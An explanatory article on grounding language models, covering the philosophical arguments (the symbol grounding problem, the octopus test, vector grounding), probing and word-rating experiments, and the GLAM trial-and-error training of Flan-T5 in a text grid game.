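# Grounding language models in environments and in interaction with other agents

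## What grounding means and why text alone was thought too little

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and most of what they learn comes from sentences that people wrote. Grounding is whatever connects a system's words, or its internal states, to things outside the text. A child who learns the word "hot" has touched hot things and heard a parent's warning, while a language model, at least at first, has only other words to learn from.

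Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disputed whether that matters, and the question has recently become practical. Researchers now let language models play text games, operate computers, steer robots and bargain with one another, then train the models on what happened.

### How a language model is made

To train a language model, a program first splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. If "she drank her coffee from a chipped" is followed by "mug", training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make "mug" slightly more probable after those words and every other token slightly less probable.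 Training thus lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far). Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that after hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "mug" and "cup", have nearby vectors.

A model at this stage continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further, first on prompts paired with good answers and then on people's judgements. Raters say which answers they prefer, a second network learns to predict those preferences as a score, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes high-scoring answers more probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this last stage as a single-step decision problem, in which the model gets a prompt, produces one whole answer and receives one score, and then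 the episode ends.

The score is a human-judged reward, because people rate the answer without seeing its consequences. If the model explains how to get a tea stain out of a mug, the rater reads the explanation but doesn't try it. For some tasks, such as mathematics, a program can check the answer and supply the score instead.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad made the classic case for doubting that text alone is enough. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains each string of characters only with other strings. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists manage with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would keep looking up one string after another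 without learning what any of them meant. Harnad adds in a footnote that the same is true of the whole of Chinese literature, so his argument is still relevant to machines that train on text from the web.

Defining symbols only by other symbols is circular. The symbol grounding problem is how to escape that circle, so that symbols mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad's answer was to tie a few elementary words to perception and build the rest from those. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can pick out a zebra at first sight, given only the description "horse with stripes". *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) reports that about 1,000 well-chosen words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a learner must already have grounded those first words, and Harnad holds that GPT-4 has grounded none of them. On this view,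 its definitions can inform a human reader, who knows what the defining words refer to, but mean nothing to the model.

Harnad's 1990 argument is about symbol systems, which he defines as machines that manipulate arbitrarily shaped tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shape. Neural networks fall outside that definition, and Harnad proposed using them to link names to sensory input. Language models are neural networks, so the argument as stated does not apply to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem returns anyway, because a vector computed from text records only how tokens relate to other tokens. To cover language models, the argument would then need the broader premise that relations among signs, however many, cannot determine what the signs are about.

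Harnad treated grounding as a problem for theories of the mind. If ungrounded systems could do everything AI researchers wanted, he saw no reason for those researchers to seek grounding. He only suspected that grounding might also improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

Thirty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. In the thought experiment in Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU*, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

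The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it, the octopus cannot tell what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send. A accepts the reply, supplying all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus cannot give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave the bear scenario to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

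Bender and Koller's argument has two premises. The first defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, where an intent is what a speaker wants to get across and concerns something outside language. The second is that the training data contain only form, meaning the marks themselves, and that form does not hold enough information to recover the relation. Bender and Koller allow exceptions to the second premise. A large collection of computer code includes tests that pair a program with its expected output, and a learner able to recognise them as tests would have partial grounding. Their definition of a language model also covers only systems trained on predicting strings, so the argument as stated does not cover an assistant that was also trained on human ratings.

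The octopus story makes a prediction about performance as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults, and they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways may never detect. Their version keeps the claim about meaning, although critics reply that text carries much more of the world's structure than the story allows. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a sceptical position that fits the newer models better, arguing that they work on text to which people have already given meaning and so avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

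### Five world scopes

If text is too little, what should a learner have besides? Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, sort the possibilities into five "world scopes", each of which takes in more than the one before:

1. a small, curated collection of text;
2. the written internet;
3. perception, meaning images, sound and touch;
4. embodiment, meaning action in a physical or simulated place;
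5. the social world.

Their running example is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system trained on a small text collection can say little beyond the fact that all three words are nouns for things one can hold. With text from the internet, it can also learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. A learner with pictures and video may find out which of them gives way when squeezed, though it will probably misjudge the force required, because people treat baseballs roughly. A learner that has handled all three can see the case for each answer, since the orange and the baseball feel similar in the hand, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and can be eaten. The social scope concerns what words do to people, as when a toddler calls someone "lame" and learns from the reaction how strong the word is.

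Bisk and colleagues give a test for each of the three upper scopes. A learner is not in the third scope if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything. It is not in the fourth if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, which rules out most simulators. It is not in the fifth unless reaching its goals requires cooperating with a human.

A conversational assistant trained on web text belongs in the second scope, and one that also takes images reaches into the third. Bisk and colleagues resist placing chatbots in the fifth, even though they talk to people, because chatbots often do not learn from individual experiences, and because a chatbot can be a means of studying social life without having any social standing of its own. Today's assistants adapt within a conversation, but their parameters ordinarily stay fixed during it. An assistant that can also run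 programs is harder to place. Nobody could list everything that might follow from typing commands into a computer, so the test, taken literally, might put such an assistant in the fourth scope. Bisk and colleagues probably did not intend this, as they wrote mostly about robots and simulated houses.

The scopes classify what a learner has experienced better than they predict which questions it will answer correctly. Bisk and colleagues expected that a learner without a body would be unable to judge whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee. Current assistants can discuss that question sensibly without a body.

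### One word, several kinds of grounding

People on both sides of these arguments use "grounding" for quite different things. The word "mug" is enough to show how they come apart.

A representation is referentially grounded when it is about a particular thing or property in the world. For example, a model's internal state for "mug" is referentially grounded if it is about mugs, regardless of who, if anyone, reads the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this kind of grounding as the central issue. They contrast it with relational grounding, the links between "mug" and words like "cup", "handle" and "coffee", which a model can clearly learn from text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that reference, if language models have it at all, arises from such links, because people's habit of referring to things has left traces in how words are used together.

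Sensorimotor grounding is a link between words and perception or bodily action. A system has it if it matches "mug" to camera images of mugs, or to the grip that lifts one. Such a link may still not explain reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it joins one representation inside the system to another, which leaves open what makes the image representation be about the mug. They conclude that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that training on human feedback may supply what is missing. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, also doubt that sensors are enough. They say that if someone sees an unfamiliar Aramaic word together with an equally unfamiliar object, the object is just one more symbol. But they think a robot needs an active body, a history of its own and dealings with others before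 its words mean anything to it.

Functional grounding is a fit between how a model uses words and how an environment works, so that the model can predict events and reach goals there. The term comes from *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which describes it as aligning a system's internal symbols with "external dynamics". A model that plays a text game may correctly predict that "take mug" works only when the cupboard is open and that a full mug spills when it falls. It has functional grounding in that game but no sensorimotor grounding, because it has never received an image of a mug. An image-labelling program can have sensorimotor grounding without functional grounding if it finds the mug in every photograph but cannot predict what happens when someone drops it.

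Common ground is what the parties to a conversation believe they share and build on, so it belongs to the conversation rather than to any single system. Suppose two people have agreed that "my mug" means the blue one with the chip. A robot that recognises and lifts mugs perfectly may still bring the wrong one if it missed that exchange, while a text-only assistant that followed it can keep track of which mug is meant without a camera.

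### Observation, action and reward

Most attempts to give a language model some of this grounding put it in a loop, where it receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a new observation that depends on that action. A system that does this repeatedly is an agent, and whatever it observes and acts on, whether a text game, a computer or a room, is its environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that prepares the model's input, carries out the commands the model writes and feeds back the results.

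An agent in a simulated kitchen might be told to put a clean mug on the table. It reads that there is a cupboard, a dishwasher and a table. It writes "open cupboard" and reads that the cupboard holds only plates. It then opens the dishwasher, finds a clean mug, carries it to the table and receives a reward of 1.

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is a partially observed decision process. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, a system for generating text games, set it out for games full of rooms and locked chests, and the kitchen has the same parts:

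| Part | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- |
| States, S | Everything that is so at a given moment: where each mug is, which ones are dirty, which doors are shut |
| Actions, A | The commands the agent can give, such as "open dishwasher" |
| Transition function, P | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action; the dishwasher door usually opens and sometimes sticks |
| Observation function, O | What the agent gets to know about the state, which excludes anything behind a closed door |
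| Reward, R | 1 at the step that puts a clean mug on the table, otherwise 0 |
| Discount, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less |

The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the language model is the policy. Because the agent never sees the full state, the policy depends on the history of observations and actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as a_t ~ π(· | o_1, a_1, …, o_t), which means that the action at step t is drawn from probabilities that depend on everything up to that point. If the agent closes the cupboard again, the kitchen looks just as it did at the start, and only the history shows that the cupboard is not worth searching again.

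Training aims to maximize the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …. With γ at 0.95, a mug that reaches the table at step 10 is worth about 0.60 and one that gets there at step 20 about 0.36, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. But opening the dishwasher, the step that mattered most, brought no reward at the time. Côté and colleagues note that most text games give a reward about once in 10 to 20 steps even under the best play, and the training procedure has to work out which of those steps led to it.

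In plain conversation, unlike in the kitchen, the model's words move no physical objects, and its environment is a person. The hidden state is what that person knows and wants, and the next message is the observation. People are unusual environments because they can be mistaken about whether the mug is clean, and a wrong answer can please them. The one-step training on human ratings leaves out most of this interaction, since the rater scores a finished answer and the model gets no second turn. In the kitchen the reward is grounded, meaning it measures what the action brought about. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued for training AI mainly on rewards of that sort.

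Training a language model through interaction with an environment or with other agents might make it reason better, including on tasks it did not train on. It might also change what words mean to the model, and either effect could occur without the other. An agent could spend a month in the kitchen and learn to find mugs twice as fast by looking in the dishwasher first, while "mug" stays connected to whatever it was connected to before. Another could start to use "mug" for anything that holds liquid, because the simulator rewards it for finding bowls as well, and reason no better than before. The experiments therefore need to be examined for each effect separately.

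## What a model learns about the world from text alone

A language model has already learned a great deal about kitchens from text before it acts in a simulated one. For example, it can describe where people keep clean mugs and how a dishwasher door opens. Researchers can easily overstate the benefits of interaction if they don't measure what the model already knew from text.

Philosophers mostly ask whether the words or internal states of a text-trained model refer to anything, which is the question of referential grounding. Experimenters ask how much information about the world they can recover from the model. A model might hold detailed information about mugs without any of its states referring to mugs, so answering the experimenters' question doesn't settle the philosophers' question.

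### Meaning from relations, reference from other people

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply to the octopus argument that concepts get something important from their relations to one another. "Big" contrasts with "small" and "safe" with "dangerous", and a model can learn such relations from text. *Denotation Without Answerability*, a post on the blog anotherpanacea, argues that an octopus that had learned these relations could at least recommend a smaller coconut for the catapult, or ask what colour the bear is before advising A whether to climb a tree.

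This account seems right about how models give useful answers, but it explains reference less well. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, and that something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. For example, if a system has learned only that A exceeds B and B exceeds C in some respect, that pattern fits three objects ordered by heat as well as three ordered by weight. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in inference.

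Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look for the outside factor in the history of words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* summarises their view as the claim that the strings in the training data come with "natural histories" of people using them to refer. Hardly anyone who mentions the mathematician Peano today ever met him. They refer to him because they picked up the name from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him. On their view, a model that picks up the name from text joins the same chain. Koch has developed a stronger version of the argument for names and some related terms.

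If this is correct, a model inherits reference from its training text and needs no camera or body. But this explains very little about what a model can do, because a poor model would inherit reference through the same chains of use as a good one. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the idea of inherited reference but similarly objects that a chain of use does not explain how a model tells Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. It proposes that an expression refers through a "profile", a whole pattern of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections. On its account, training turns the traces of such profiles in text into numerical relations, which would make a model's reference real but derivative.

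Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject all of this. They hold that a model's output is literally meaningless because the model lacks the intentions a speaker needs to mean anything. The two sides disagree about whether a word's meaning on a given occasion depends on its public history or on the mind of whoever produces it. Experiments on language models will not resolve this disagreement until both sides agree on what counts as an intention.

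### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as the words it produces. In the 2026 version of their argument, a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions, which they take from theories that explain what a mental state represents by the state's function.

The first condition is that the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But smoke doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it, so representation requires more than carrying information.

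The second condition is that evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection favoured them because detecting edges was useful, which makes detecting edges their function. Firing when there is no edge counts as an error only because they have that function.

Language models seem to meet the first condition indirectly. People perceive and handle things and then write about them, so text carries information about the world, and a model trained on text picks some of it up. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with what most people know about enriched uranium. Few of us have been near it, but we can still talk about the real substance because of what we learned from books and other people.

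The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a model for predicting the next token, which depends on what the text says rather than on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their main argument on the later training with human ratings, which favour accurate answers, among other things. If this training strengthens an internal state because the state helps the model give true answers, the state has acquired the function of tracking the facts, and it misrepresents them when it leads to a false answer. They also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains. For example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game does better if some internal state tracks the position of the pieces.

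The argument is weakest in its reliance on human raters. Raters reward an answer for seeming true, so if they share a mistaken belief, training will strengthen whatever states help the model repeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a related worry by pointing out that representations can be wrong most of the time, as when a nervous animal keeps detecting predators that aren't there. But that doesn't settle whether training gave the model's states the function of tracking facts or of tracking what raters believe. For most everyday questions the two coincide, and the argument has no obvious way to separate them. A grounded reward would separate them, because whether the mug is on the table doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

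Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory data alone would not settle the question of grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would have all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could want, but it would still have learned only from records of other people's dealings with the world. They think it would differ from a language model only in degree, by having more information. The example is a warning for anyone who hopes to ground a model by showing it more video, because the model would still only watch people do things like open a cupboard, without doing them itself.

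### Indirect access and fresh mistakes

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding at issue but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* reaches a similar verdict by a more formal route. It starts with a person in some situation h, meaning what the person knows and wants to find out. The person can consult reliable written sources and draw conclusions from them, or put a question to a model and interpret its output. The model's answer is sound if

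P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if every claim in the answer is among those that a well-informed person could have drawn from the sources. A hallucination is a claim outside that set. On this definition a hallucination can be true by luck, and a sound answer can be false if the sources are wrong. Ambiguous questions make soundness harder. If one person types "Where is Paris?" with France in mind and another with Texas in mind, an answer is safe for both only if it is sound on either reading.

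The diagram behind this analysis has an arrow from the person to the world, which stands for experience, but the model's route has no such arrow. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that it is missing, but they think an indirect link can be enough, as it is for people who learn about uranium from a book. Those people have handled other metals, though, while a text-trained model has handled nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that depending entirely on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. The two sides therefore disagree about whether all of a system's links to the world can be indirect.

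Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that even if a model's states have content, it doesn't follow that the model can discover and repair a new mistake. Take the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it from a reading on a calibrated instrument, with logs and standards that would expose an error. A language model working from text alone can produce it because such numbers are common in that kind of document. The sentence has the same meaning in both cases, and the same facts would make it true, but only the laboratory has a way to find out if it is false.

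Reynolds calls the ability to detect and repair new errors "corrective control" and attributes it to a model together with its tools, records and checkers. A model trained on text inherits the effects of corrections people made before its training ended. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code can also correct new errors as it works. Reynolds therefore predicts that each added source of feedback should help mainly with the tasks that need it. Looking up documents should help where the model lacks a record. Training on people's preferences should improve conversational fit before it improves responsiveness to facts, and images should help with some perceptual tasks before they help with careful measurement. Reynolds presents these predictions as untested, and the theory would lose support if extra sources of feedback helped equally with every task.

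### Reading a model's internal states

Whatever a model's states refer to, researchers can check what information they contain. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a new vector. A probe is a small formula that tries to read some fact off those vectors. To look for latitude, a researcher gives the model the names of many cities, records the vector h that one layer produces for each, and finds the weights w and constant b that make

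latitude ≈ w · h + b

as accurate as possible. The researcher then applies the formula to cities that played no part in fitting it. If the estimates are still good, the layer contains information about latitude, in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract.

Coelho Mollo and Millière review several early results that surprised people who thought text contained only form. Liétard and colleagues (2021) probed language models for the coordinates of cities and countries and for whether two countries share a border. Every model beat chance, and larger ones did better. In the same year, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of models' vectors for colour words corresponded to a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) notes that Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) recovered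 coordinates in time as well as space.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) used prompts instead of a probe. They gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical screen codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. They also drew small grids out of text characters, labelled a few positions with words such as "left" or "northeast", and asked about positions and directions they had not labelled. GPT-3 did well on the colours. It also generalised to new directions, even when Patel and Pavlick rotated the grid. This suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to one another, not just that north is usually at the top. The smaller models they tried could not do this.

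A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. A botanist can read past rainfall from tree rings, but the tree doesn't use that record. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model's representations refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that mappings between two sets of things are very easy to find, so a match between a model's colour vectors and real colours isn't enough to make the vectors refer to colours.

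Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by altering the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes. Research on models trained on board games has found internal states that encode the position and affect the model's moves. Chlapanis and colleagues did something similar with everyday concepts. They identified features in Google's Gemma models that track how closely a word relates to the senses or to social life. When they strengthened those features, the models produced more associations of the matching kind.

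*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for the mechanism that connects a word to evidence about the world. In its experiments, the same idea appears both as part of a described environment and as an ordinary word. The model might receive the environment's token for a train and have to predict the word "train". Nobody tells it which tokens go with which words. The researchers compared cases where the evidence matched the word with cases where it didn't, and found that ordinary training on prediction was enough for the model to learn the connection.

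The connection was strongest in the middle layers, where the researchers traced it to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads seem to gather the evidence into a few positions, and others carry it to the position just before the word the model must predict. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* reports the same pattern in dialogue about images and in two modern types of network, but not in an older recurrent type.

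In the text version, the "environment" is made of tokens, so the model learned a link between two kinds of input, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding applies here too. The result matters more for functional grounding. An agent in a text game is in much the same position, because when it reads that the cupboard holds only plates, it has to use that information in choosing its next words. Learning to predict text seems to give a model the mechanism for this before any training by trial and error.

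### Where models and people disagree about words

If text leaves something out, the gap should show in words for sights, smells and movements. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. They gave nearly the same instructions as in the surveys to four models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. Each model rated the words four times on 18 scales, including how exciting a word is, how much one experiences the thing by smelling it, and how much one experiences it by moving one's torso.

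Two people don't agree perfectly about such things either. So Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. They counted the cases in which they could find no evidence that the model did worse:

| Kind of scale | Example | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensorimotor | How exciting is the word? | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
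| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | How much do you experience it with your torso? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Agreement falls from the top row to the bottom, but the pattern differs between the two companies. When Xu and colleagues compared how the words were arranged relative to one another, OpenAI's models agreed with people almost as well on the sensory scales as on the non-sensorimotor ones, but the correlation dropped by about 0.2 on the motor scales. Google's models already agreed less with people on the sensory scales, and their agreement on the motor scales was not significantly different from that. The pattern did not depend on whether the words were concrete or abstract.

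Xu and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved on the text-only models GPT-3.5 and PaLM most on the scales most closely tied to vision. In human ratings, how easily people can imagine a thing correlates strongly with how much they experience it by sight (0.69), while taste and sight are almost uncorrelated (0.01). The strength of a scale's correlation with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

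That is decent evidence that images helped, but the companies also changed other things between one model and the next, and Xu and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot. Something besides images probably contributed, because the later model also did better on taste, and a picture of a lemon doesn't convey its taste. In their comparison with individual raters, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short.

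It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from lacking a body. Xu and colleagues suggest that motor knowledge may depend more on bodily experience, or that people may describe their movements less often in writing. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study by Wu and colleagues, who trained models further on some of the human ratings and found that their performance improved substantially. This training gave the models no bodily experience, so part of the gap may have been due to information they already had but did not use when asked for a rating.

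Chlapanis and colleagues found a sharper contrast of this kind, between rating words and saying what they bring to mind, in 21 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models first rated 751 nouns on scales such as the senses, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. The models were also given 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked what came to mind. People often mention feelings and situations, but the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions. None scored above 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better at this task, and the models' answers were much more like one another's than like people's.

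A model can thus know how people connect a word to experience but not use that knowledge unless prompted. This is more relevant to whether grounding enriches meaning than to whether it improves reasoning. These experiments don't show that a model with unusual associations for "justice" reasons worse about it, or test whether its words refer to anything.

### Matching words to pictures

Models trained on text and models trained on images represent the relations between things in surprisingly similar ways. If the vector for "cat" is near "dog" and far from "lorry" in a language model, an image model's vector for a picture of a cat tends to be near those for dogs and far from those for lorries. This makes it possible to match words to pictures with very few examples.

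*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a learner already knows which pictures go with certain words. It then has to match two new words, such as "mug" and "horse", with a picture of each. The learner measures how similar each new word is to all the words it knows, and how similar each new picture is to all the pictures it knows. It picks the pairing that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. For example, if "mug" is close to "spoon" and far from "dog", it should go with the picture that is close to the spoon picture and far from the dog picture.

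With about 21 known pairs it was right about 80% of the time, and with 83 pairs about 90%, where guessing would give 50%. It did better when it learned the first pairs in roughly the order in which children learn words. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. With a set of ten categories, which is small enough to try every possible matching, they got up to 100% right. A more practical version of their method classified the pictures in a standard test with 51.1% accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

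Some researchers take such results as a sign that all sufficiently good models converge on the same underlying reality. Ramidi and Scharp think this goes too far. The similarity could come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from the particular environments people live in on Earth. People also tend to photograph the same things they write about. Whatever the cause, a model can learn much of the arrangement from text and may need only a few fixed points to connect it to images.

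A thought experiment from the AI alignment literature explains why a little contact with the world might be enough to ground a language model. In it, a detailed encyclopaedia of the world is printed in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read, so it is nearly useless on its own. A short text in both Linear A and English, if long enough to work out the language, would make the whole encyclopaedia readable. Almost everything a reader then learned would have been in the encyclopaedia from the start.

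A short key works only because the encyclopaedia's writers lived in the same world as its readers. If someone had filled the volumes with random characters, any key that turned them into an encyclopaedia would have to contain the whole encyclopaedia. Real text also contains clues to its own meaning. Suppose one unknown word means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal" and another seems to mean "fur". If the two nearly always appear together, "rabbit" is the better guess. The matching experiments use such clues on a much larger scale.

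The encyclopaedia's reader, like the cryptologists in Harnad's dictionary example, already knows a language. For a model, a picture or a sensor reading would have to take the place of that language. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with their critics about whether that is enough for reference, but the analogy can serve as an account of useful knowledge without settling that dispute.

What a model has already learned from text complicates any measurement of what interaction adds. If an agent becomes much better at finding mugs after practising in a simulated kitchen, it may have learned new facts, such as which cupboard is usually empty, or it may have learned how to apply what it had already read. Testing the agent somewhere new can distinguish the two. Facts about one kitchen should help little in a workshop, but an agent that has learned to apply its reading should also be better at finding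 a spanner there, provided it has read about workshops.

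## Learning by trial and error in text and software environments

In 2023 Thomas Carta, Clément Romac and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error in a text game, then changed the game's objects, commands and language to see what the model could still do. They called their method GLAM and described it in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the term "functional grounding". Newer methods use larger models and different update rules but follow much the same trial-and-error loop.

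### One step of GLAM

The environment, BabyAI-Text, is a text version of an older grid game. The agent stands in a room, sees part of it, and has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens doors. Its task might be to go to an object, put one object next to another, or unlock a door, which requires first finding the key of the same colour. Eight other objects serve as distractions. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

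At each step, a program writes a prompt that lists the possible commands, the goal, the last three observations, and the two commands that came between them. An observation might mention a green key two steps in front of the agent. The language model is the 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5.

The model doesn't write its command. Instead, the program asks how probable the model finds each command as a continuation of the prompt. A command a consists of tokens w_1, w_2 and so on, and its score is the sum of their log-probabilities:

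score(a) = Σ_j log p(w_j | prompt, w_1, …, w_{j−1})

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(a) = e^score(a) / Σ_b e^score(b)

Suppose there are only three commands, and "go forward" scores −2, "turn left" −3 and "drop" −5. Raising e to those powers gives 0.135, 0.050 and 0.007, which add up to 0.192. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The program draws a command at random with those probabilities. The agent therefore turns left about a quarter of the time, even though "go forward" has a higher score, so it can discover if turning left was better.

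Longer command names tend to score lower because each extra token adds another negative number to the score. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, a four-token command would start with a quarter of the probability of a two-token one, regardless of what the commands do. Training can correct this. The method's advantage is that it needs no new output layer, so what the model learned from text about the words "go forward" affects its choices from the start.

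The program updates the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that developers also use with human-judged rewards. A small network attached to the model estimates how much reward to expect from the current position. Suppose the estimate was 0.4, and the agent turned left and went on to reach the goal for a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, the result was 0.6 better than expected. This difference, called the advantage, sets the strength of the update. The score of "turn left", which had a probability of 0.26, rises in proportion to 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, and the other scores fall in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.71 and 0.04. If the agent had done worse than expected, the score of "turn left" would fall and the others would rise. PPO also limits how far one update can move a probability, because a single lucky attempt is weak evidence.

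Unlike in training on human ratings, the game decides what the agent sees next, so the model has to learn how the game responds.

### What the agent learned

GLAM's model learned quickly by trial and error because it had already been trained on language. It succeeded at 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps and at about 90% after 600,000. Carta and colleagues gave the same amount of practice to a copy of the network that had kept its word vectors but lost the rest of its language training. The copy was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. A more conventional agent, which received the grid as symbols instead of sentences, had almost reached 40% by then.

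The model also seems to have learned from pretraining which commands to ignore. When Carta and colleagues added the useless commands "sleep", "do nothing" and "think", learning slowed for the other agents but not for GLAM's model.

The model still performed well when the objects were new. Nouns it had not seen in the game, such as "tree", made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" reduced its success by only 13%. It did much worse when the commands changed. With synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", it succeeded 12% of the time, an 87% drop, though Flan-T5 without the training succeeded only 1% of the time. It also succeeded 12% of the time on a new combination of familiar instructions, picking up one object and then another, compared with 7% before training and 5% for random choice. When Carta and colleagues translated the simplest task into French, a language Flan-T5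 had seen in pretraining, the trained model succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random choice. The trained model may have kept repeating a few wrong commands, while a random agent sometimes reaches the right object by chance.

This is functional grounding, because the model could use phrases like "two steps in front" to reach an object, whatever the object was called. But the grounding was narrow. Someone who knew English and had learned what "go forward" does would have no trouble with "move ahead", whereas the model had learned something closer to which strings of characters work in this game. The result also has little bearing on reference, because an agent can walk up to a "faze dax", and be rewarded for it, without any idea of what a faze dax is.

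### Trial and error against imitation

Imitation learning is usually cheaper, since the model only has to copy recorded actions. Carta and colleagues compared the two on the task of going to an object, with 400,000 steps of practice in one case and 400,000 recorded moves in the other:

| How the model learned | Usual objects | Invented names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial and error (GLAM) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
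| Copying the trained GLAM agent | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Copying a hand-written program that always succeeds | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Copying a perfect player gave only 0.73, which is a little surprising. The usual explanation is that a perfect player rarely gets into difficult situations, so its recordings contain few examples of recovering from them, and the imitator doesn't know how to recover after its first mistake. Carta and colleagues did not test this explanation. With invented names, the lead over copying the GLAM agent shrinks to 0.04, which is within the margin of error.

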